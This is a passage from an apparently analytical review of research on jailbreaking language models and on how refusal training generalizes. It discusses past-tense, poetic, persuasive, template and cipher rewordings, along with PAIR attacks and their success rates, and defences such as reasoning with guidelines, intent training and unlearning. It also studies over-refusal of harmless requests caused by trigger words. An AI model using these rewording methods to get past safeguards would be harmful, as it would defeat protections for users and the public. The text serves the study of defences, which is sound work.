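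Besides changing the tense, both rewrites turned commands into questions and shifted the focus from what the user wants to do to what other people did or will do. A present-tense question such as "How do people steal garden gnomes?" would help separate the effects of these changes from the effect of tense, but the experiment did not include one.

Later work suggests that the kind of help a user asks for can strongly affect whether a model refuses. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) rewrote 116 requests for help with misconduct and tested them on eight models. Refusals rose from 52% to 88% when the requests asked whether the act was acceptable instead of asking for help with it. The models still recognised at least 94% of the rewritten requests as misconduct, so a failure to notice wrongdoing can't explain the difference. The two rates may be hard to compare, though,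 because a model can turn down a question about acceptability by answering "no". *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that refusals disappeared when the researchers changed what a fully cooperative answer would provide. A model that responds to such changes is not necessarily using a shortcut, because a request's harmfulness depends partly on what the answer would provide.

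### The fine-tuning repair

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests put in the past tense. They picked 50 of the 100 requests at random, produced 394 past-tense versions of them and paired each version with the reply "Sorry, I can't help with that." They kept the other 50 requests for testing. To stop the model from refusing everything, they added ordinary conversations from a public data set to the training data.

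Every mix had the same number of refusals, but the number of ordinary conversations varied. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages. Over-refusal is the share of JailbreakBench's 100 borderline but harmless requests that the model refused.

| Refusals in the mix | Ordinary conversations | Attack success, plain | Attack success, past tense | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
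| No fine-tuning | – | 0% | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | about 19,300 | 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | about 7,500 | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | about 3,500 | 0% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | about 900 | 0% | 0% | 61% |

The attack rates in the first row are for all 100 requests. In the other rows, one request changes the rate by two percentage points, so there is no real difference between 0% and 2%.

A few hundred examples were enough to stop the attack on requests the model had not seen in fine-tuning. Among the fixes that stopped it completely, the one with the least over-refusal raised the rate from 3% to 22%. With the 2% mix, the attack still worked on a quarter of the requests, but this compares well with Llama 3 8B, where the attack worked on 27% and the model refused 19% of the borderline requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve the trade-off.

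The model may have learned that harmful requests remain harmful in the past tense, or it may have learned to refuse questions about what people used to do. Either rule would fit the 394 examples and stop the attack on the test requests, which came from the same benchmark and rewriting model as the examples. How well the ordinary conversations could correct the second rule depends on how many of them contained harmless questions about the past, which the paper doesn't report.

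The over-refusal test can't settle this either, because the researchers did not put the borderline requests into the past tense. It does show that the fine-tuning changed more than the model's response to past-tense requests, since a rule limited to those would not have made it refuse 61% of the borderline ones. An ability to tell which requests are harmful would not have done so either. The model apparently became more likely to refuse any request on a sensitive subject, at least when the fine-tuning data included few ordinary conversations.

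A two-by-two test of tense and harmfulness would need harmless questions in both tenses, such as "How did people make butter in the 1800s?" and "How do people make butter?" If the repaired model refused the past-tense questions more often, it would have learned to treat the past tense as a new cue to refuse. Harmful questions in the future tense would also show whether the repair extended beyond the wording in the examples.

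Fine-tuning can tie refusal to a format in this way. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) deliberately tied compliance to a format by rewarding OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests written as maths problems. Each training step included 16 harmful requests, each in both plain and mathematical form. On new requests, harmful answers increased most for maths problems, somewhat for requests written as code, and barely for three other forms.

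### Paraphrases and questions written from answers

Addepalli and colleagues wanted questions that a user might ask without trying to trick the model. They began with the 100 JailbreakBench requests and had a model without safety training write answers of about 200 words. They selected the long, harmful answers and asked GPT-4o to write ten varied questions that would elicit each one, which gave about 1,000 questions per request. For instance, an answer about stealing gnomes might mention that gravel is noisy, and GPT-4o might then write "Which garden paths make the least noise?" The researchers told neither model to write a jailbreak and did not use the target model's replies to improve the questions.

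For comparison, they asked GPT-4o for about 1,000 straightforward paraphrases of each request. The next table gives the average share of questions that succeeded, calculated from the reported counts, and the share of requests with at least one successful question.

| Model | Plain request, one try | Average paraphrase | Average question from an answer | At least one paraphrase | At least one question from an answer |
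|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 2.2% | 3.6% | 67% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 53% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 68% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29% | 26.4% | 12.3% | 92% | 99% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 11% | 18.2% | 7.1% | 88% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 35.7% | 9.5% | 91% | 97% |

The averages are more informative about how refusal generalizes than the last column, which the paper emphasises. GPT-4o withstood almost 98% of the paraphrases, so its refusals can't have depended much on the exact wording of the benchmark. On GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B, the average paraphrase succeeded no more often than the original. The high rates for at least one success come largely from having 1,000 tries. When Addepalli and colleagues required at least 100 successes per request, GPT-4o's rate fell to 6% for paraphrases and 8% for questions written from answers.

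The researchers suspect that developers had trained the three models at the top of the table on the JailbreakBench requests, which would explain why those models refused every original but let through a few paraphrases. This would be a mild version of the plain-wording problem, since the models still refused most of the paraphrases.

Some of the successes are also doubtful. The judge saw the new question but not the original request, so it could count an answer as harmful even if the answer didn't give what the original asked for. One published example starts with a request to explain a form of bribery and ends with a narrow question about one participant's role. The questions also succeeded less often as they became closer in meaning to the original request.

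The judge, GPT-4o mini, wrongly flagged 10.5% of the safe answers in the human-labelled set and missed 22.7% of the unsafe ones. An average success rate of 3.6% could therefore include many false positives. The low rate for repeated plain requests suggests that the judge seldom mistook a refusal for a harmful answer, but it doesn't show how accurately the judge classified answers to milder questions.

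Small changes in wording also affect refusals of harmless requests. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), replacing one word with a synonym reduced wrongful refusals by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025), Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan also found that some models refused one version of a harmless prompt but answered another with the same meaning.

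### Newer models and other rewritings

More recently, *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) used past-tense prompts to obtain forbidden images from three image generators, and the future tense was again less effective. The attack kept adding historical detail after a refusal, so it tested more than a change of tense. The paper's success rates are also inconsistent with one another.

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) offers a better-controlled comparison on chat models. The researchers had another model turn 1,200 harmful prompts into poems. They sent each prompt once in prose and once in verse to 25 models, and the same three model judges scored both versions. Average attack success rose from 8.1% in prose to 43.1% in verse, but the increase varied widely between models.

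| Model | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat V3.1 | 8.8% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 43.4% |
| Grok 4 | 16.0% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% |

The word "universal" in the paper's title is too strong, since verse made Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly safer. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may fail to understand the request in a poem. Their 20 handwritten poems succeeded 62% of the time, but they don't report how often the same requests succeeded in prose, so that figure is weak evidence about the effect of verse.

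*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) found a similar difference (10.4% for prose and 46.9% for verse) using the same benchmark and rewriting model. The agreement makes a chance result unlikely, but any changes of meaning introduced by the rewriting model would affect both experiments. A poem also adds metaphor and often a story, either of which could hide the harm. The comparison is strong evidence that style affects refusal, but weaker evidence that models use prose as a sign of harm.

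Persuasive rewording has also had uneven effects. Luo and Han gave plain requests and persuasive versions 80 attempts each. Persuasion raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 11% to 41%, but lowered it from 9% to 3% on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. With five attempts, three well-known persona templates succeeded on at most 1% of requests on either model, while plain requests succeeded on 7% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude Sonnet 4. Luo and Han think the likely reason is safety training against fixed personas. That would fit a model that refuses the template itself, but they did not check this by testing harmless requests inside the templates.

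Models that refuse plainly worded harmful requests still answer some reworded ones. Before its additional training, gpt-oss-20b answered none of the plain harmful requests in *It's Just a Small Weapon* but gave harmful answers to 8.1% of the requests rewritten as maths problems.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested persuasive rewording on three of Anthropic's 2026 models, with one attempt and no feedback. It succeeded 3.00% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Fable 5, so rewording raised the success rate of plain requests by at most those amounts. Fixed disguises succeeded 0.17% and 0.04% of the time, respectively, over roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. Fable 5.1, the update to Fable 5, was less resistant to rewording than its predecessor, with persuasion succeeding 7.63% of the time.

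## Refusal training tested on attacks it never saw

Outside researchers usually can't check whether a commercial chatbot's safety training included past-tense questions. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, avoided this problem by training their own models to refuse. These models refused nearly every plainly worded harmful request but answered many that came in unfamiliar forms. Wang and colleagues attribute this to "superficial shortcuts". Their experiments establish the failure well, but the evidence about its cause is weaker, partly because they didn't test harmless requests in the same forms.

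### Training data and test prompts

Wang and colleagues started from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 3.1, which Meta had pretrained on text but not taught to chat or refuse. They fine-tuned each model to imitate GPT-4o's refusals of harmful requests and its helpful answers to harmless ones. They used two data sets, a small one with 800 harmful and 2,500 harmless requests and a large one with 5,000 harmful and 30,000 harmless requests.

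The familiar test consisted of 200 plainly worded harmful requests from two benchmarks. Four other tests used attacks of kinds that the refusal data did not cover:

- Jailbreak Chat wraps the same 200 requests in popular templates from a website where people share jailbreaks.
- SelfCipher tells the model that the conversation is in cipher, gives it a role and shows it examples of harmful questions with answers.
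- The past-tense test uses 100 questions of the kind Andriushchenko and Flammarion devised.
- The persuasion test surrounds 50 requests with invented justifications, such as academic research.

Each model answered every prompt once, always choosing the most probable next word (greedy decoding). Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, then judged each answer against the original request. The table gives the attack success rates after refusal training.

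| Test | 8B, small data | 8B, large data | 70B, small data | 70B, large data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 7.5% | 3.5% | 11.0% | 1.5% |
| Jailbreak Chat | 31.5% | 45.5% | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| SelfCipher | 50.0% | 58.0% | 96.5% | 94.5% |
| Past tense | 66.0% | 50.0% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion | 84.0% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 72.0% |

### More refusals of the same kind

The larger data set made both models safer on plain requests and past-tense questions but more vulnerable to Jailbreak Chat. The rise from 84% to 92% for persuasion on the 8B model amounts to only four requests, so it may be noise.

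Wang and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. When they used more training data, the SelfCipher attack succeeded more often on all three models, and its success rate on Gemma rose from 56.0% to 87.5%. The Jailbreak Chat attack succeeded less often on Gemma and Mistral but more often on Qwen.

A shortcut based on the style of the training requests could explain why extra data helped so little against templates, because the additional harmful requests came from the same collection as the first 800 and probably shared their style. But it would not explain why past-tense questions became less effective.

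The large data set also changed more than the number of refusals. Harmful requests fell from 24% of the data to 14%, and the 8B model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 8.3% to 63.1%. A model that is much better at following instructions may also be better at following a role-play, which would fit Wei and colleagues' account of competing objectives. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed to add harmful requests while keeping the harmless ones fixed.

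### One safe answer in many

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether their models lacked the knowledge to refuse unfamiliar attacks or had it and failed to use it. They used best-of-N sampling, randomly sampling N answers to each prompt, and counted an attack as unsuccessful if Llama Guard labelled at least one answer safe. Repeated attacks are usually scored the opposite way, with one harmful answer enough for the attack to succeed.

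The next table gives the results for the 8B model with the large data set.

| Test | One greedy answer | Best of 8 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 3.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Jailbreak Chat | 45.5% | 20.5% | 5.0% |
| SelfCipher | 58.0% | 34.0% | 16.5% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 64.0% | 32.0% |

The researchers went up to 128 answers per prompt and concluded that the models have enough "latent safety knowledge" to handle these attacks. But a model can pass this test while almost never refusing. By the formula for repeated tries, a model with an independent 2% chance of a safe answer on each try gives at least one in 128 tries with probability

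1 − 0.98^128 ≈ 0.92.

A model that gave harmful answers 98% of the time would therefore appear to withstand the attack on 92% of requests. With 64 answers, its attack success rate would be 27%, close to the 32% for persuasion.

The best-of-8 results are a little more informative. On Jailbreak Chat, sampling eight answers cut the attack success rate by more than half, which would require roughly an 8% chance of a safe answer on the requests where the attack had succeeded. In the past-tense test, 20 of the 100 requests produced no safe answer in 64 tries. The model probably answers most of those 20 safely less than 5% of the time, so they show little sign of hidden knowledge.

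A safe answer is also not necessarily a refusal. Random sampling can produce rambling or irrelevant text, which Llama Guard could correctly label safe even though the model has not recognised any harm. If Llama Guard mislabelled 2% of harmful answers as safe, the result would be the same 92% for an attack that always worked.

Two comparisons would make the evidence more useful. The researchers could run the same test on the base model before refusal training, to see how often it already gives safe answers. They could also put harmless requests into the same templates, as in the two-by-two test.

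### A bound on errors with unfamiliar prompts

To explain why refusals don't carry over, Wang and colleagues borrow an inequality from domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from one kind of data and then have to work on another:

ε_test(M) ≤ ε_train(M) + d_M(p_train, p_test) + λ

- M is the model, and ε is its error rate, which here means the attack success rate.
- ε_test is the error on unfamiliar attacks, and ε_train is the error on prompts like those in training.
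- p_train and p_test are the distributions from which the familiar and unfamiliar prompts come.
- d_M measures how far apart the model's internal representations of those two distributions are.
- λ is the error that remains because of the limits of the model itself.

For the 8B model, the 3.5% on plain requests can stand in for ε_train. SelfCipher's success rate was 58%, so if the bound holds, d_M and λ must together account for at least 54.5 percentage points. More training data of the same kind could reduce ε_train by at most 3.5 points.

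Because the inequality gives only an upper bound, a small sum on the right guarantees that the model will handle the new attacks well, but a large d_M doesn't mean that it will fail. Wang and colleagues state the bound informally and do not calculate d_M or λ, so it is a way to organise the problem.

A large d_M also doesn't distinguish a shortcut from mismatched generalization, since either could produce it. A model that has never needed to detect theft inside a long story may represent such stories very differently from short questions, even if it doesn't rely on any misleading cue.

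### Plots of internal representations

Wang and colleagues judged d_M by eye. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers used principal component analysis to reduce each list from layer 22 to a point in a two-dimensional plot. Layers 15, 17 and 20 gave similar results.

In the refusal-trained model, plain harmful requests formed a group well apart from harmless requests. The unfamiliar attacks overlapped with the harmless requests, away from the plain harmful ones. In two models with other kinds of safety training, the attacks were closer to the plain harmful requests and separate from the harmless ones.

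This pattern is consistent with the higher attack success rates, but a refusal shortcut is only one possible cause. Templates add length, characters and instructions to a request, so a model might represent these prompts differently regardless of what it had learned about refusal. A two-dimensional plot also leaves out most of the information in the activations, so the model may separate the groups in ways the plot doesn't show.

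The comparison between models is also uneven. The refusal-trained model started from a Llama 3.1 base model, while the two models with better separation started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta had already trained to refuse. No plot shows that chat model on its own, so the better separation may have existed before the additional training.

The most useful addition to the plot would again be harmless requests inside jailbreak templates. If a request for a bedtime story and a request for help stealing a gnome appeared close together when put in the same role-play template, the plot would be separating prompts by template. If they appeared far apart, the model would be representing some difference in content even when it failed to refuse.

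### Training a model to reason before it answers

Wang and colleagues argue that short refusals teach a model too little about why it should refuse. They instead train the model to write out its reasoning about every request before it answers. They build the training data in three steps.

1. They put a set of guidelines before each request and have GPT-4o write its reasoning followed by a final answer. The guidelines ask it to work in steps, give each step a safety score between 0 and 1, and check those scores before answering.
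2. One model checks that the reasoning follows the guidelines, and Llama Guard checks that the final answer to a harmful request is a refusal. The researchers discard examples that fail.
3. They delete the guidelines from the prompt and train the new model to produce the reasoning and the answer from the request alone. This technique is called context distillation.

If a user asks such a model how to take a neighbour's gnome, it might identify the request as help with theft, consider the effect on the neighbour and give its draft answer a low score before declining. The user sees only the final answer.

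The table compares the two kinds of training on the large data set. It also includes PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting a request after seeing the target model's replies. PAIR had about 60 tries per request and needed only one success.

| Test | 8B, refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
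| Jailbreak Chat | 45.5% | 4.0% | 70.0% | 4.0% |
| SelfCipher | 58.0% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 19.0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 44.0% | 72.0% | 38.0% |
| PAIR | 96.0% | 68.0% | 94.0% | 58.0% |

These are large improvements on attacks absent from the training data, although persuasion and PAIR still succeeded often. Training on the reasoning examples also improved more than safety. With the small data set, the 8B model scored 66.9% on GSM8K after reasoning training and 8.3% after refusal training. Some of the safety gain may therefore come from the models getting better at working through prompts in general.

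Wang and colleagues then found that most successful PAIR attacks relied on invented roles or scenarios. They added an instruction to watch for unethical requests even in virtual situations, and the success rate dropped to 14% on the 8B reasoning model and 4% on the 70B one. The same instruction did not lower the rate on the 8B model with ordinary refusal training. This shows that the reasoning models could use a written warning, but PAIR was no longer an unseen attack because the warning was based on it. The researchers did not report whether the warning made the models refuse harmless role-plays.

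The results of adding further guidelines to the training data call for similar caution. The added guidelines covered ten points, including the user's intent and the historical context, and they lowered the 8B model's rates to 12% for past-tense questions and 30% for persuasion. An earlier version of the paper, *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge for Enhancing Safety Alignment* (2025), matched those two points to those two attacks and predicted that adding them would help.

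### Which part of the reasoning matters

The researchers removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. These results are for the 8B model with the small data set.

| Training | Plain requests | Jailbreak Chat | SelfCipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 7.5% | 31.5% | 50.0% |
| Reasoning in steps | 2.0% | 30.0% | 2.5% |
| Reasoning and safety scores | 1.0% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| Reasoning, scores and a final check | 0.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% |

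Training on reasoning alone removed almost all of SelfCipher's effect but barely changed Jailbreak Chat's. In one published example of a template attack, the model trained on reasoning alone described the request as harmful but answered it within the role-play. The model that also scored its reasoning gave its planned answer a safety score of 0.0, the lowest possible, and still answered. The only model that refused was the one trained to check its scores before answering.

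In that example, the model identified the harm in its reasoning but answered anyway. This looks more like competing objectives than a shortcut that hides the harm. SelfCipher may work differently, since reasoning was enough to stop it even without an explicit link between the score and the answer. But written reasoning doesn't always show what determined an answer, so a few examples can't establish how either attack works.

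The quality of the reasoning examples also made a large difference. When DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B wrote them instead of GPT-4o, the 8B model answered 18% of plain harmful requests and 64% of past-tense ones. Both rates were higher than for the model trained only to imitate GPT-4o's refusals. The ten additional guidelines reduced the rates to 2% and 34%.

### Starting from a model that already refuses

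The high attack success rates come from a simple version of refusal training, in which a base model imitates short refusals. Wang and colleagues also applied their method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared it with representation rerouting and latent adversarial training, which train the model's internal activations instead of its written reasoning.

| Test | Original chat model | With reasoning | With representation rerouting | With latent adversarial training |
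|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jailbreak Chat | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| SelfCipher | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Past tense | 21% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| Persuasion | 32% | 26% | 4% | 2% |

The original chat model already withstood 98% of the Jailbreak Chat prompts, so the 45.5% success rate for Jailbreak Chat does not hold for every model that has learned to refuse. Meta may have used more varied data or better methods, or it may have trained the model on these well-known templates.

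Reasoning gave a clear improvement on past-tense questions, but the difference on persuasion was only three requests out of 50. Both methods without reasoning did better on these two tests. Representation rerouting's advantage on past-tense questions is less certain, because the table uses a model released by the method's developers. When Wang and colleagues repeated the training themselves, past-tense questions succeeded 13% of the time. Adding representation rerouting to the reasoning model lowered the success rate to 3% for past-tense questions and 8% for persuasion.

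Latent adversarial training made the model refuse harmless requests more often. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain dangerous-sounding words, it scored 80%, where a higher score means fewer wrongful refusals. The original chat model scored 95% and the reasoning model 92%. Representation rerouting scored 99%, but its training data included XSTest.

### Training a model to state the user's intent

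Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained models on a narrower kind of reasoning, in which the model stated what the user wanted before answering. The training data contained 100 disguised harmful requests. A teacher model received each one with its plain version, explained how the first led to the second, and wrote a safe reply. The data also included several hundred harmless requests with similar statements of intent. The statements did not label any request as harmful or harmless, because a wrong label could have led the model to refuse a harmless request.

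The researchers tested three chat models on the 100 JailbreakBench requests and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4.1 gave the model's answer the highest harmfulness score. Besides PAIR, the next table includes a fixed template with a story inside a story, and another template to which a program adds an optimised string of characters. "Extra refusal training" means fine-tuning on plain harmful requests and safe replies. The "intent prompt", another group's method, asks the model to analyse the user's intent without training it to do so.

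| Model and attack | No defence | Extra refusal training | Intent prompt | Intent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, PAIR | 88% | 98% | 32% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, nested story | 49% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, optimised string | 90% | 92% | 17% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, PAIR | 99% | 100% | 89% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, nested story | 63% | 5% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, optimised string | 99% | 94% | 92% | 49% |
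| GPT-4.1 mini, PAIR | 98% | 96% | 60% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, nested story | 86% | 69% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, optimised string | 63% | 48% | 48% | 0% |

Extra training on refusing plain requests did not make any of the three models more resistant to PAIR. Wang and colleagues similarly found that more data had limited benefit. Asking for the user's intent stopped the nested-story attack but left Qwen almost defenceless against the other two.

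Intent training did much better, but it also included disguised harmful requests, which extra refusal training did not. The obvious control would pair the same 100 disguised requests with ordinary refusals. An appendix experiment compares pretrained Llama models trained with and without statements of intent, and the statements again helped against PAIR. But the description doesn't make clear whether both models were trained on the same disguised requests.

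Training Llama to state the intent of requests was not enough without examples of uncovering a hidden intent. When Yeo and colleagues trained it on harmless requests only, it remained very vulnerable. Its answers became steadily less harmful as the researchers added disguised requests, and about 60 gave most of the benefit.

Some of the attacks may also have been weaker against the intent-trained models. The optimised-string attack normally searches for characters that make the first word of a harmful answer more likely. This doesn't work on a model that always opens with a statement of intent, so the researchers had the attack search for an absence of refusal phrases instead, which gives it less guidance at each step. A stronger adaptation might raise the success rates.

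Yeo and colleagues also tested more directly whether the models had failed to recognize the harm. They took PAIR prompts that had succeeded against the original models and added the statements of intent that the trained models had written for those prompts. GPT-4.1 mini then resisted nearly all of the attacks and Llama resisted many, but Qwen improved only a little. This suggests that GPT-4.1 mini could refuse once the hidden request was stated openly, whereas Qwen often answered even then. Any change might weaken prompts selected because they had worked, so adding a neutral sentence of the same length would have been a useful comparison.

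Extra refusal training also made the models refuse more of XSTest's harmless requests. Intent training made Llama and GPT-4.1 mini refuse fewer of them. For example, Llama correctly understood a question about how to "smash" an exam as asking how to do well on it.

### Deliberative alignment and later reasoning models

OpenAI had already used a related method on its o1 models. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) argued that safety training often fails because models must answer at once and infer the rules from labelled examples. Their method teaches the model the text of the rules so it can recall the relevant ones while reasoning.

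The training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model without safety training receives a request together with OpenAI's policy on the subject and writes reasoning that cites the policy. A second model discards poor examples. The researchers then remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules unaided. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a judge rewards answers that comply with the policy. The judge sees the policy and the answer but not the reasoning, because rewarding the reasoning directly might teach the model to write deceptive reasoning.

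In a published example, o1 receives a request in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. The model decodes the message, identifies the attempt to trick it, finds the relevant rule and refuses. Once decoded, the message is a plain harmful request, which ordinary refusal training already handles well. This may explain why reasoning works so well against encodings and less well against persuasion, where the justification remains after the model restates the request in plain words.

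On StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark where higher scores are safer, GPT-4o scored 0.37, o1-preview 0.66 and o1 0.88. Guan and colleagues used the reinforcement-learning reward for o1 but not for o1-preview. The three models differ in much more than their safety training, so the scores don't isolate the effect of reasoning about policy. Guan and colleagues also report strong generalization to unfamiliar safety problems.

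Other researchers' tests of reasoning models have given mixed results. The o1 models still answered harmful requests reworded as questions about the past. Harmful requests written as poems worked far more often on Gemini 2.5 Pro than on GPT-5, although both models can reason before they answer. Comparing models from different companies can't show how much of that difference comes from the reasoning. A better test would try the same attacks on one model with its reasoning switched on and off.

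## Words that set off refusal and words that switch it off

If a model's refusals depend on certain words, it should make two errors: refusing harmless requests that contain those words and answering harmful requests that don't. The experiments with past-tense questions and jailbreak templates could detect only the second error, because the researchers did not try the same wordings on harmless requests. *Safety Mirage* tested the same models for both errors by changing how a request opens. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced wrongful refusals to harmless phrases in the training data, and *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) removed loaded words from the harmful requests in popular benchmarks.

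### Tests of over-refusal

*XSTest* (2023) is an early test of how models handle harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to blow up a balloon. One version of Llama 2 answered that question, while another responded that it was not meaningful. *XSTest* attributes such failures to "lexical overfitting", an oversensitivity to particular words and phrases. Changing the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model, affected how often models refused, but not consistently enough to make them both safe and helpful. Later work has also looked for lexical overfitting in reasoning models and guard models.

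OR-Bench (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea on a larger scale. It has 80,000 automatically generated prompts in ten categories, including a subset that strong models find hard, plus some toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything. Xue and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 with most of its refusals removed, and it refused 16.8% of the hard prompts. After they trained it to refuse harmful requests, it refused 99.85% of the same prompts.

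These scores don't show why a model refuses. A model that refuses the balloon question may be reacting to "blow up", or it may refuse almost anything. To find out, researchers need to know which words accompanied refusals in training and then change them.

### One opening word

*Safety Mirage* studied LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about pictures, and VLGuard, a set of safety examples that pair pictures with questions. More than 80% of VLGuard's harmless questions begin with "what", while every request that begins with "share" is harmful. A model could use these words to sort much of the data into harmful and harmless, even though neither word has anything to do with harm.

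After fine-tuning on VLGuard, LLaVA refused nearly all of the harmful test requests. The researchers then reworded harmful requests to open like the harmless training questions, and harmless requests to open like the harmful ones. The original and reworded requests together fill all four cells of the two-by-two test. The table gives the refusal rates of the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, with one try per request.

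| Requests | Opening typical of harmful requests | Opening typical of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99.8% (original) | 70.1% (reworded) |
| Harmless | 91.8% (reworded) | 4.5% (original) |

The columns are only approximate, because the original requests keep whatever openings they had. Still, the opening clearly had a large effect, changing the refusal rate by 30 percentage points for harmful requests and 87 points for harmless ones. The model also used the rest of the request. When requests opened like harmless ones, it refused 70.1% of the harmful requests and probably few of the harmless ones. When they opened like harmful ones, it refused almost everything.

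With the changed opening, 24.7% of harmful requests got a relevant answer on one try and 55.0% within three tries, compared with 0.2% for the original requests. Most of the increase from one try to three comes from repetition, since three independent tries at 24.7% would succeed at least once about 57% of the time. The researchers counted any relevant answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, so these rates may include answers that discussed a request without helping anyone carry it out.

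The rewording also made the harmful requests easier to answer. Without safety fine-tuning, LLaVA gave relevant answers to 64.3% of the original requests and 74.4% of the reworded ones, mainly because fewer of its answers were irrelevant. But the model without fine-tuning refused few requests in either wording, so the easier wording is unlikely to explain why the fine-tuned model's refusals fell by 30 points. Paraphrases without the changed opening were also ineffective against the fine-tuned model. The comparison is simpler for harmless requests, because LLaVA refused 0.4% of them with either opening before fine-tuning. The same pattern appeared in a 13-billion-parameter model and when the researchers blurred the pictures or changed their colours.

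Results from another model in the study, trained by preferences on a different data set, SPA-VL, are good evidence that a word's effect depends on the training data. Many questions in SPA-VL, both harmful and harmless, began with "what", and the training favoured refusals. Rewording harmless requests to begin with "what" raised this model's refusal rate from about 39% to 79%, although the same word had made the VLGuard model less likely to refuse.

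The researchers attacked the SPA-VL model using an opening word that was rare in its training data. The success rate on one try rose from about 12% to nearly 30%. The model can't have learned a strong association between a rare word and answering, so this result fits mismatched generalization at least as well as it fits a shortcut.

### Unlearning instead of refusal

Refusal training lets a model connect any word in a harmful request with refusing. *Safety Mirage* proposes machine unlearning, which trains the model on harmful material without using a refusal as the target output, and tests two methods.

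Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material. For each harmful example x, it reduces

‖M(x) − c·v‖²,

where M(x) is the list of activations in certain layers, v is a fixed list of random numbers and c sets their size. As this distance shrinks, the activations carry less information about the harmful request and answer. Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the model assign harmful examples a lower probability than it did before. Both methods also train on ordinary examples to preserve the model's other abilities.

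The table compares versions of the 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers tried each harmful request with a changed opening three times and each harmless request once.

| Training | Harmful answered, original | Harmful answered, reworded | Harmless refused, original | Harmless refused, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Refusal training | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
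| NPO | 2.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| RMU | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

Unlearning apparently reduced both errors, but the RMU model had largely stopped refusing and gave irrelevant answers instead. It refused 4.8% of the original harmful requests and answered 94.0% with irrelevant text. The NPO model refused 51.1% and gave irrelevant answers to 46.4%.

This also weakens the evidence on harmless requests. The over-refusal test counts only refusals, but an unlearned model that mistook a harmless request for a harmful one would often give an irrelevant answer instead. RMU lowered accuracy on four standard picture-question tests by at most 1.8 percentage points, so the model could still answer ordinary questions, but those tests don't use the misleading openings. The researchers would need to check whether answers to the reworded harmless requests were relevant.

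### Harmless remnants of harmful requests

Most harmful requests contain harmless passages longer than an opening word. For example, a model trained to refuse "Can you help me plan a visit to my neighbour's garden and steal his gnome?" learns to refuse a sentence that is mostly about visiting a garden. Xue and colleagues called the harmless parts "refusal triggers" and tested whether training on the full request makes a model refuse them.

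They had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request, then rewrite the request with only the harm removed. For the gnome request, the harmless version might be "Can you help me plan a visit to my neighbour's garden?" They then checked that GPT-4o answered this version normally, and repeated the process if it refused.

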